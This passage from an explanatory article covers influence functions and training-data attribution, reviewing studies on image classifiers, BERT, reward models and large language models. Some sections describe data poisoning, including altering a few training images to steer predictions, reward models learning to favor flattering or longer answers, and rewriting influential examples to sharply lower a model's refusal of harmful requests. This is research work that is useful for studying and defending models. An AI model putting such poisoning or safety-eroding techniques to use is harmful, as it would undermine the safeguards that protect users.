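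The case was easy for two other reasons. Koh and Liang knew that the errors concerned children, and anyone who knew this could also have found the problem by counting the children in the training data and their outcomes. Almost all the evidence about children came from four patients, so each had a large effect, unlike one tagged X-ray among thousands. *Delta-Influence*, a paper on deliberately corrupted training data, reports that leading influence methods often fail to trace a model's abnormal behavior to the corrupted examples that caused it.

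### Two models that recognize the same fish

Koh and Liang also compared two models that gave the same correct answer. They trained both on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was Inception v3, an existing neural network in which they retrained only the last layer. The other was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which judged how similar two photographs were by comparing their pixels.

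For one test photograph of a fish, training images with very different pixel values had almost no influence on the support vector machine's prediction. Among the similar images, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly hurt it. In the neural network, influence was much less related to pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Koh and Liang also looked at the two most helpful images for each model and concluded that the network had picked up the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched images superficially.

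The conclusion about clownfish is an interpretation of a few photographs, unlike the relation between influence and pixel distance, which was measured. Someone else might conclude from the same photographs that the network had responded to the color orange. Recoloring the test fish while keeping its shape would help to settle this.

Looking at influential images can mislead, because changes too slight for a person to notice can alter a model's predictions. In another experiment with this network, Koh and Liang found that for each of 335 of 591 test images, they could flip the prediction by making such a change to a single training image. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Infusion* by altering 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Across 2,000 trials, the share in which the retrained model chose a class they had picked in advance rose from 10% to 37%. The effects on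 small language models were weaker, and the method worked best at amplifying behavior that a model had already learned.

A training image can affect a prediction through a pattern that people cannot see. An analyst who looks at the top-ranked images will naturally name a visible feature they share, but that feature may not be what made them influential.

### Influential sentences and highlighted words

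Sentences are easier to inspect because a person can read every word. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied influence functions to the language model BERT on two tasks: deciding whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, and deciding whether one sentence implies another, with training pairs from MNLI. They used 10,000 training examples for each task, and the models reached accuracies of 89.6% and 84.6%, respectively. Scoring all 10,000 examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a graphics processor. They explained predictions on 50 opinion sentences and on 30 sentence pairs from HANS, the test set that separates word overlap from meaning.

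The researchers first checked whether the rankings reflected how much the training examples affected the model's predictions. For each test input, they removed 10% of the training examples, retrained the model, and measured the change in its confidence in the original prediction. They repeated this with five random starting points. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Training examples removed | Opinion | Implication |
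|---|---|---|
| Those that most supported the prediction | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Those that most opposed it | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Those with scores nearest zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random examples | −1.67 | +0.13 |

Removing the supporting examples clearly lowered the model's confidence. The evidence for the other end of the ranking is weaker. In the opinion task, removing those examples changed confidence by 0.17, with a margin of error of 0.50, so the true change may be zero, although removing random examples lowered confidence. The test also removed 1,000 examples at a time, so it can't show whether the top few, which an analyst would read, are in the right order.

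Han and colleagues then compared influence scores with saliency maps. Their maps scored each word as positive if it supported the prediction and negative if it opposed it. They took the most supportive word in each test input and found the training examples that contained that word and had the predicted label. In the opinion task, these examples were more influential than those that contained a word with a middling or negative score. In the implication task, they were less influential.

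In a second comparison, they deleted one word from the test input and ranked the training examples again. The table shows how much of the top 0.1% (ten examples) stayed the same.

| Word deleted from the test input | Opinion | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middling | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most opposed | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Deleting the most supportive word should change the ranking of training examples most, because the model then has less reason for its prediction. This happened in the opinion task, but in the implication task, deleting the most opposed word changed the ranking more. Han and colleagues suggest that influence functions may suit implication better, because the answer depends on how words combine, and a saliency map can only highlight words one by one.

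That is plausible, but the disagreement doesn't show which method was right. The two methods don't have to agree, since a word can strongly affect an output even if no particular training example is responsible. A better test would be to edit the words and see whether the output changed as the map predicted.

### Measuring word overlap among influential examples

One of the HANS pairs was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager." The model correctly answered that the first implies the second. The training pairs with the most influence on this answer were about unrelated topics, including price caps and a visit by a president's mother, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. Han and colleagues suspected that the model had relied on this overlap instead of learning how passive sentences work. They couldn't have suspected this from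 accuracy alone, because the answer was right.

To measure the pattern, they fitted a curve that predicts a training pair's word overlap from its influence score s:

overlap ≈ a + bs + cs²

They standardized the scores, so a score of s = 10 is ten standard deviations above the average. The coefficient c is positive if pairs at both ends of the ranking have more overlap than pairs in the middle. Both ends matter because a pair with high overlap can support or oppose a prediction, depending on its label. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, a c of 0.0033 adds 0.33 to the predicted overlap of a pair ten standard deviations from the average.

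| Test inputs | Average c for word overlap |
|---|---|
| HANS pairs, model answers that the first sentence implies the second | 0.00328 |
| HANS pairs, model answers that it does not | 0.00330 |
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.00065 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on overlap for ordinary sentences than for HANS. They also took HANS pairs in which the first sentence implied the second and added "not" to the second sentence. The coefficient for overlap then fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They interpret this as two spurious features competing.

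The numbers could also arise because influential training examples tend to resemble the test input. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, but few ordinary pairs do. Adding "not" to the second sentence introduces a negation and a word that the first sentence lacks. The coefficients would therefore move in the same directions if they measured resemblance. If c measures how far overlap determined the answer, it also seems odd that c is almost identical for the two possible answers.

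Han and colleagues say that finding a feature in the most influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model used it. It may not be necessary either. When the two-weight hospital model fitted all four of its training examples perfectly, every influence score was zero, even though the model relied entirely on the tag.

### Preferences for longer and more flattering answers

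Chatbots learn partly from people's judgements. Labelers compare two answers to the same question, and a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If labelers tend to choose long or flattering answers, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of this. Longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, and training can greatly amplify a slight preference for length.

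Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tried to find the comparisons responsible. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public data set by the AI company Anthropic. In one version they changed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer, and in another 4.17% to favor the more flattering one. They then trained a reward model on each version, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B.

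Min and colleagues measured how training comparisons influenced the reward model's loss on a separate set of comparisons that they considered free of the bias being studied. For length bias, they used 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was helpful and short, and for flattery, 171 in which it was helpful and objective. A training comparison looks suspicious if giving it more weight would raise this loss.

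The researchers used AUC to measure how well the influence scores separated altered comparisons from unaltered ones. The AUC was 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for scoring methods based on the model's uncertainty or the distance between examples. The influence scores also did better than asking GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful, but both models date from 2024.

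Min and colleagues then applied the length test to the original labels, without planting any errors. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most suspicious scores to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This review doesn't show that length caused the mistakes, since a labeler can prefer a long, poor answer for other reasons.

The success of this method depended on the comparison set. When Min and colleagues took the comparisons from a different public data set, the AUC fell to 0.620. Fifty well-matched comparisons were enough to detect the altered labels accurately, but the researchers had to decide in advance to look for length or flattery and choose comparisons without it. Like a controlled edit, the method tests a feature that the researcher has already named.

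People sometimes need a long answer, so length isn't always spurious. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which reducing the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labelers favored the longer answer.

In another experiment, Min and colleagues partly automated the step of identifying features from examples. They simulated an expert and a non-expert who gave different weights to an answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used influence scores to divide the non-expert's comparisons into those that helped the reward model match the expert and those that hurt. They then used a simple classifier to find how the two groups differed on the four qualities and to adjust the non-expert's weights. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. No one had to read the examples, but only because people had already rated every answer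 on the four qualities.

### What the influential text has in common

Nobody has rated such qualities for most of the text that language models learn from. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They used the EKFAC approximation to make the calculation practical and drew many of their conclusions by reading the top-ranked passages. *Under the Influence* reports that they observed surface features driving the scores more than meaning did, but it adds that in larger models, influential passages seem to share more abstract structures with the output.

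Reading the passages can't establish why they rank highly. *Under the Influence* therefore reports a test with small language models in which the researchers knew which training sentences contained a given grammatical construction or fact. They counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property in question. The share varied widely:

- up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars"
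- up to 51% for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation
- up to 30% for reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself"
- up to 35% for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland

A search for shared words did better for reflexives, with a score of 100%, and worse for three of the other four properties tested.

Many of the remaining sentences were less directly relevant. For example, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". This kind of influence is reasonable, but it makes the analyst's job harder, because an analyst who found that sentence near the top of a list could take it as evidence about injuries, boys or pronouns.

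The results for facts are harder still to interpret. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Those that mentioned just one may have made "Paris" a more likely answer in general, without helping the model connect it with France. Sentences without a full verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten, though most of them also named a correct part of the fact, so this share overlaps with the other two. The paper attributes these to a step that adjusts for the size of each gradient, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence. A sentence's high rank can therefore partly reflect how the researchers scaled the scores.

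*Small edits, large models* (2026) illustrates the difference between finding influential documents and finding the influential features in them. It examines 125 edits that a small group of volunteers made to Wikipedia, using three kinds of evidence: retrieval of related text, estimates of how the model would differ without a document, and fine-tuning experiments. All three indicated that the edits affected what models said about animal welfare but not about unrelated topics. Their agreement is better evidence than a ranking alone would be.

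The Wikipedia study doesn't settle which wording mattered. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a related paper, reports that concrete language about companies' commitments had more total influence in that study than evaluative scorecards. But when *Assert, don't describe* compared descriptions of the same scenarios, evaluative and moralizing text shifted a model more than concrete sensory detail did. The two results are compatible because a company's commitment and a description of an animal's surroundings are concrete in different ways, so "concrete" would be a poor guess at what made the documents about commitments influential.

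### Changing part of an influential example

Another way to find out what matters in an influential example is to change one part of it and retrain the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this with the pairs of instructions and responses that teach a language model to follow instructions. They traced how readily four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer questions that had no reliable answer. They did this by calculating influence on the average probability of suitable refusals to 300 such questions.

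Many of the top-ranked examples, both those that supported declining and those that opposed it, involved unanswerable questions. In one supporting example, the prompt was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that a fictional character doesn't have one. In one opposing example, the prompt was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them anyway.

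Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, which casts doubt on the scores' predictions. Luo and colleagues then kept the instructions but replaced the responses. All four models declined unanswerable questions more often when the new responses were refusals, and less often when they were attempts to answer. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting the same number of random examples, so the influence scores had helped to find instructions for which the response mattered.

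They repeated the experiment with one of the models, this time on refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's scores on two safety tests after they replaced responses with ones that discouraged refusal. A higher score means safer behavior.

| Examples rewritten | HarmBench | Harmful prompts from WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| Those that most supported refusal | 0.416 | 0.334 |
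| Random examples | 0.631 | 0.346 |

On HarmBench, rewriting the influential examples did about twice as much damage as rewriting random ones. On the WildJailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage, so nearly all of the effect came from the new responses rather than from the choice of examples. Without the random comparison, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole effect to the influence scores.

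### Unusual examples that dominate the ranking

A training example can rank highly for many different outputs because the model fits it badly. Koh and Liang point out that in logistic regression, an example's influence is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose two examples are otherwise alike, but the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.1 for the other. The second has 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90 times as much influence. Outliers and mislabeled examples therefore tend to rank highest whatever the test input is.

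Influence functions can help clean training data. Koh and Liang reversed the labels (spam or not spam) on 10% of 4,147 training emails, then ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking them in order of loss or at random. But a mislabeled email that ranks near the top for hundreds of predictions explains very little about any one of them.

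*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured this repetition in a network trained on CIFAR-10. It found the five most helpful training photographs for each of 10,000 test photographs. Only 4,869 different photographs appeared in these lists, out of a possible 50,000. The network gave the correct labels of the photographs in the lists an average probability of just 0.511.

Their remedy is to divide the influence score by the size of the change in the parameters that reweighting the example would cause:

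relative influence = influence score / ‖H⁻¹g‖

Here g is the gradient of the example's loss, H is the Hessian, and the double bars mean the length of the vector. The score depends on whether an example moves the parameters in a direction that matters for the test input, so an outlier no longer ranks first just because it moves them a long way. With this score, 26,430 different photographs appeared in the lists, and the average probability of their correct labels was 0.928.

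The five-patient example shows how this can affect the search for a spurious feature. For the patient with clear lungs and a misleading tag, (1, 0) had the largest influence score, 0.375, against −0.156 for each tag-only example. The model also fitted (1, 0) worst. Dividing the scores by the lengths of H⁻¹g, 0.280 and 0.113, gives relative scores of 1.34 and −1.39. The tag-only examples, which contributed most to the error, now rank first by absolute value.

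Barshan and colleagues offer a second version that divides by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss. It gives 1.06 for (1, 0) and −1.02 for the tag-only examples, so (1, 0) stays narrowly ahead in absolute value. When scores are this close, the choice of formula determines which example ranks first.

Relative influence also serves a different purpose from ordinary influence. In a classifier of handwritten digits, removing the example with the highest ordinary score changed the parameters and the losses about ten times as much as removing the one with the highest relative score. Barshan and colleagues suggest using relative influence to explain a prediction to a user, but accept that high-loss examples may be more useful for debugging a model. Searching for spurious features is a kind of debugging, and unusual examples may be the reason a model relies on such features,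 so it would be sensible to look at the top examples by both scores.

### Choosing which output to explain

A ranking also depends on the output the researcher chooses to explain. *Concept Influence*, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, argues that when researchers use a single test example, influence functions often rank training text that shares words with that example above text that caused the behavior. It proposes tracing an internal concept instead. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over 300 questions, so that the wording of any one question would matter less.

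*Under the Influence* scores each training sentence by its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on an incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". What the two versions share, such as the boy and the injury, contributes similarly to both influences, so the subtraction largely removes it. The subtraction was essential for finding relevant examples of reflexives and of words like "anymore". For facts and for the "There are few cars" construction, using the correct sentence alone gave a fairly similar ranking of training sentences.

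The choice of which output to investigate matters even in the two-weight model. Suppose the hospital investigates the output for a patient with both visible pneumonia and the tag, (1, 1), instead of the patient with clear lungs. The tag supplies 0.75 of this patient's output of 1.25, but the tag-only examples have the scores smallest in magnitude, at −0.031, compared with −0.125 for (1, 0) and 0.094 for the other two. Each tag-only example makes little difference because the lungs and the tag point to the same answer for this patient, so the training data constrain the output well. To find the examples behind a suspected spurious feature, a researcher should therefore start with inputs on which that feature and the proper one point to different answers.

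## Whether influence scores predict the effect of retraining

Reading the top-ranked training examples is worthwhile only if those examples affected the output. An influence score predicts that effect, and leave-one-out retraining can test the prediction.

### Close agreement in small models

Koh and Liang ran this test on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 digits and picked a test digit that the model misclassified. For the 500 training digits with the largest scores, the predicted changes in the loss on that test digit closely matched the changes after retraining. The faster calculation, which estimates the Hessian from randomly drawn examples, was also accurate with 50,000 draws, fewer than the number of training digits.

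They then trained a neural network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the digits. This network broke the formula's assumptions because it had not reached a minimum after 500,000 training steps and its Hessian needed damping. Even so, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential digits. To measure the actual changes, Koh and Liang removed a digit and continued training from the network's existing parameters for 30,000 steps. They did not train a new network from scratch, which matters for the later disputes.

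The figure of 0.86 is a Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual changes lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Other studies use the Spearman correlation, which compares only how the two sets of numbers are ranked. Neither measures whether the predictions are the right size. In the five-patient example, the Pearson correlation is 0.999 even though every prediction is much too small.

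### Lower correlations in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, extended the test to larger networks. They began with tiny iris-flower classifiers, for which they could calculate the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation between influence scores and the effect of retraining was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The calculation used no shortcuts for inverting the Hessian, so they can't explain these drops.

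For larger image networks, the 40 training images with the most influence on the highest-loss test image were removed one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the predicted and actual changes, from the shallowest network to the deepest.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network like Koh and Liang's | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
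| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlation clearly declines with depth. The effect of weight decay is less consistent, since three of the five networks had higher correlations without it on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is based on one test image and 40 removals, so low correlations have a margin of error of roughly 0.3, and small differences in the table are unreliable.

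For the small network with weight decay, the correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.92 for one digit to 0.38 for another. It was much lower for training digits with low scores than for the most influential ones. Analysts usually look only at the most influential training examples, where the scores are most accurate, but they can't tell from the scores alone how well they predict the effect of retraining for a particular test image.

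Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a network of 25.5 million parameters. For two random test images, the correlations between the scores and the retraining results were below 0.15. This is weak evidence against the scores, because the retraining results were mostly noise. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image in 1.2 million could easily have a smaller effect than that.

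In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to these experiments because they thought the reason for the fragility was unclear. They examined how researchers validate the scores, starting with models that do meet the convexity assumption.

### Five reasons for the disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

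1. **Starting point.** Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the influence formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. A large network can fit the same data in many ways, so the two can lead to different models.
2. **Damping.** Adding λ to the diagonal of the Hessian is equivalent to penalizing any movement away from the trained parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
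3. **Unfinished training.** If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even if nobody removes an example.
4. **Linear approximation.** The formula extends the slope at the starting point in a straight line, all the way to complete removal.
5. **Inexact solution.** For large networks, a program only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

In the two-weight hospital model, unfinished training can make the effect of removing an example look smaller than it is. Suppose training stopped at weights of 0.4 on the content and 0.6 on the tag, instead of continuing to 0.5 and 0.75. The output for the new patient is then 0.2. If the hospital removes one tag-only example and trains to the minimum, the output falls by 0.2, to 0. But finishing the training on all five examples would have raised the output to 0.25, so the removal itself accounts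 for a fall of 0.25.

Bae and colleagues measured five sources of disagreement between influence scores and retraining in networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modeling. They removed 20 random examples from each network's training data, one at a time. The starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the disagreement. For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the inexact solution were at least ten times smaller. In a small language model, unfinished training contributed the most.

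This partly contradicts Basu and colleagues, who found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results. They also blamed depth, whereas Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. Both groups agree that weight decay can help. Bae and colleagues explain that it makes the training loss behave more like the strictly convex loss in the derivation.

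### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues argue that the starting point, damping and unfinished training make influence functions estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining, rather than estimate that effect badly. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is how the trained model would change if it had to fit one training example less well while keeping its outputs on the training data and its parameters close to their present values.

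Let v be the trained parameters, w the new ones, N the number of training examples and z the example to remove. The PBRF is the w that minimizes

(1/N) × sum over all i of Dᵢ(f(w, xᵢ), f(v, xᵢ)) − (1/N) × (loss on z at w) + (λ/2) × ‖w − v‖²

The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on z, which cancels the pull that z had during training. The third is the damping penalty. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output a is from an old output b by comparing the loss ℓ with its straight-line approximation at b:

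D(a, b) = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) − ℓ′(b) × (a − b)

For half the squared error, this simplifies to ½(a − b)², which doesn't depend on the label. The first term therefore trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs, whether or not they are correct. At w = v, the first and third terms are both zero, their minimum, so the trained model already minimizes their sum even if the original training stopped early.

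Without damping, the PBRF for the stopped hospital model is a fall of 0.40 in the new patient's output, compared with a fall of 0.25 between two fully trained models. The fall is larger because the stopped model's error on the tag-only example is −0.4 instead of −0.25, so cancelling that example's effect on the model changes the output more. If the hospital had finished training, the PBRF without damping would exactly equal the leave-one-out result.

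The table gives three measurements of how well influence scores predicted the change in test loss on MNIST, each a Pearson correlation.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

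The scores correlate well with the PBRF but barely with retraining. They are less accurate at ranking the examples, since LeNet's Spearman correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. The choice of examples may also partly explain the low correlations with retraining. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably have very little effect, while Koh and Liang, like Basu and colleagues, tested the ones with the highest scores.

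Researchers have largely adopted this interpretation. Grosse and colleagues used it in their study of large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton version of the formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. It is exact for an infinitesimal change in a training example's weight, so predicting the effect of removing the example completely still relies on a linear approximation.

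### How quickly the predictions fade

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion by following the training process. They examined five assumptions behind influence methods and argued that four of them can be repaired.

The first assumption is that the loss is strictly convex. They prove that this isn't necessary. If the Hessian has an inverse, a small change in one example's weight creates a new stationary point (where the gradient is zero) close to the old one, and the usual formula gives the direction to it. The second assumption is that a program can invert the Hessian reliably. In one of their image networks, the most negative curvature was about −5, while a typical penalty was about 0.0001, so reasonable damping wouldn't remove the negative curvature. They recommend calculating influence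 only in the directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative.

The third assumption is that the training path doesn't matter. Even if a nearby stationary point exists, retraining may not reach it. A method called TracIn is meant to account for the path by adding up the products of training and test gradients at several stages of training. It doesn't need the Hessian, so it takes less computation. But it relies on a fourth assumption, that the effects of separate steps add up, when in fact changing one step changes all the later ones.

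Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term. Let d be the rate at which the parameters change when one example gets more weight, η the step size, H the current Hessian, and g the example's current gradient. Each step of ordinary gradient descent gives

new d = d − η(g + H × d)

TracIn leaves out H × d. If the parameters are at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, and the steps are small enough, d stops changing when H × d = −g. Solving for d gives the original influence formula, d = −H⁻¹g.

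If the loss curves downward in some direction, d can grow instead. With a curvature of −5 and a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies the part of d in that direction by 1.05, so it would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps. This breaks the fifth assumption, that the final parameters change roughly in proportion to a small change in an example's weight. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between two training runs. This limit grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, and the actual distance also grew exponentially in their experiments.

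They then measured influence directly by continuing to train the model with a slightly lower weight on one training example. They compared the result with a run that used the original weight but was otherwise identical, including the order of the data. Each experiment covered 32 training examples and 16 test inputs, and they repeated it nine times with different selections. For the language model BERT, the scores were good predictors of the differences in test loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For a ResNet trained on photographs, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

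These results fit with those of Bae and colleagues, who point out that stopping training after a limited number of steps has a similar effect to penalizing movement away from the starting point. In both accounts, influence functions describe small changes to an existing model.

### Whether the answer helps to explain a prediction

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't depend on exact leave-one-out results. A developer looking for mislabeled examples, for instance, needs a good list of candidates to check. They conclude that influence functions aren't inherently fragile and that they accurately estimate a quantity other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

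Schioppa and colleagues are more critical of how researchers have used the scores, but they also found that the scores can help correct a model's errors. When a model misclassified an input, they took up to 50 training examples that supported the wrong prediction, relabeled them with the input's correct class, and trained for at most 50 more steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabeling random examples of the same class. For the ResNet, it improved the success rate by only 2% on average, possibly because the scores were less accurate there.

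Whether this is enough for an explanation depends on what the analyst wants to claim. If the tag-only X-rays have the highest scores for a patient with clear lungs, that is reasonable evidence that reducing their influence on the existing network would change this patient's output, but poor evidence that a network trained without them wouldn't have relied on the tag. That network might learn the tag from other X-rays, whereas the PBRF keeps the outputs on those other X-rays close to what they are now. Testing whether the reliance came from the tag-only X-rays therefore requires retraining without them.

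The removal check by Han and colleagues gives some support for using influence scores in this way, though only for large groups of examples.

### Small changes that alter the explanation

Even an accurate influence score describes only one test input, and the ranking of training examples may differ for an almost identical input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) demonstrated this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by adversarially searching for input changes that alter the explanation but not the predicted class.

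They trained the last layer of an existing network to distinguish roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 photographs, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. In the formula q · H⁻¹g, only the test gradient q depends on the test photograph, so they used the gradient-sign method to change the photograph in the direction that would most reduce the influence scores of its three most influential training examples.

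Changing a photograph's color values by up to 8 brightness steps each, too little to notice, left an average of only two of the five most influential training photographs in the top five. Across the training set, the scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the network became more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, but the most influential photographs changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. An analyst who saw only the second list would probably not guess that the network had responded to yellow petals.

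Saliency maps were just as easy to alter. Ghorbani and colleagues tested three ways of making them on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly. Random noise as strong as the deliberate changes left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in common between the old and new maps, and the deliberate changes had a larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the deliberate changes moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the image as a truck. Influence scores were more resistant to random noise. Changes of about 10 steps reduced the Spearman correlation between the old and new scores only to 0.8.

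Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the methods may be working correctly. A saliency map measures the slope at one image, so if the slope is very different at a neighboring image, the map should be different too. In that case, the fragility is in the network. But a finding that disappears after an invisible change to the image still doesn't show that the network relies on the tag or the petals in general.

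A researcher can check a saliency map by making controlled edits to the input. A misleading map might lead the researcher to test the wrong feature, but it can't change the measured outputs. Influence rankings have no check that takes as little compute. Calculating them for several slightly altered copies of the input would at least show whether the top training examples stay the same, though not whether removing those examples from the training data would have the predicted effect.

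### Different models from the same data

Retraining is also an uncertain standard because it doesn't always give the same result. Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order, so two networks trained on the same X-rays can give different outputs for the same patient.

This means that measuring the effect of a single example takes a very large number of training runs. Suppose removing one X-ray lowers the model's average output for a patient by 0.01, while that output varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. Comparing one run with the X-ray to one without it would mostly measure chance. To estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.005, a hospital would need about 3,200 runs with the X-ray and 3,200 without it.

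*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. This can reveal influential examples that a comparison of averages would miss. For instance, if every run gives a patient 0.5 with a certain group of X-rays in the data, but half of the runs give 0.1 and half give 0.9 without it, removing the group leaves the average at 0.5 but makes the diagnosis depend on random differences between runs.

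They also find that influence functions emerge from this approach as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which calculates an example's effect by differentiating through the steps of training. This result doesn't require a convex loss, so it gives influence functions a justification besides the PBRF. But it concerns distributions over training runs, so it doesn't guarantee that a score will be accurate for the particular network a hospital has installed.

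### Calculating influence through the whole training process

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, deal with randomness by fixing it. They separate the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

average error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

No method can reduce the variance between training runs by learning more about the data. If a model's output for a patient is 0.3 in half of the runs and 0.7 in the other half, the best single prediction is 0.5, and its average squared error is still 0.04. But if the researcher keeps the same starting parameters and the same order of data, this variance is zero. The prediction is then about how this specific model would have turned out with different training data.

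MAGIC estimates the effect of retraining by calculating the derivative of the final output with respect to the weight of every training example. It works backward through every training step, using the chain rule to add up each example's direct effects while accounting for how later steps carried them forward. It doesn't need to assume that training reached a minimum, or to approximate the training path with a Hessian calculated at the end.

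Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and comparing the predicted losses with those after retraining. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also about the right size. This suggests that using a derivative was sound, and that the earlier failures came largely from how researchers approximated it and from randomness between runs.

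MAGIC requires "smooth" training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change's effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom say that researchers can often construct a smooth version of a procedure, but the results then describe a model trained with that version. A hospital could not use MAGIC to explain a network it bought without the training data or a record of how the seller trained it.

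The effect of removing a random set is also easier to predict than the effect of removing the examples that matter most for a spurious feature. Removing a random 1% of the X-rays leaves about 99% of the tagged ones in place, so the model can still learn the association. Removing every tagged X-ray is a much larger change. In the two-weight model, the original formula predicted only a quarter of the effect of removing both tag-only examples, even though it gives the exact derivative, so calculating the derivative more accurately would not fix the error.

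Koh and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Across several data sets and types of groups, the summed scores of a group correlated highly with the actual effect of removing it but consistently underestimated that effect. When a group is added instead, the scores tend to overestimate the effect. These experiments used models with convex losses, and Koh and colleagues left neural networks as an open question. Bae and colleagues later found that the error from the linear approximation rises sharply as more examples are removed.

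### Costs

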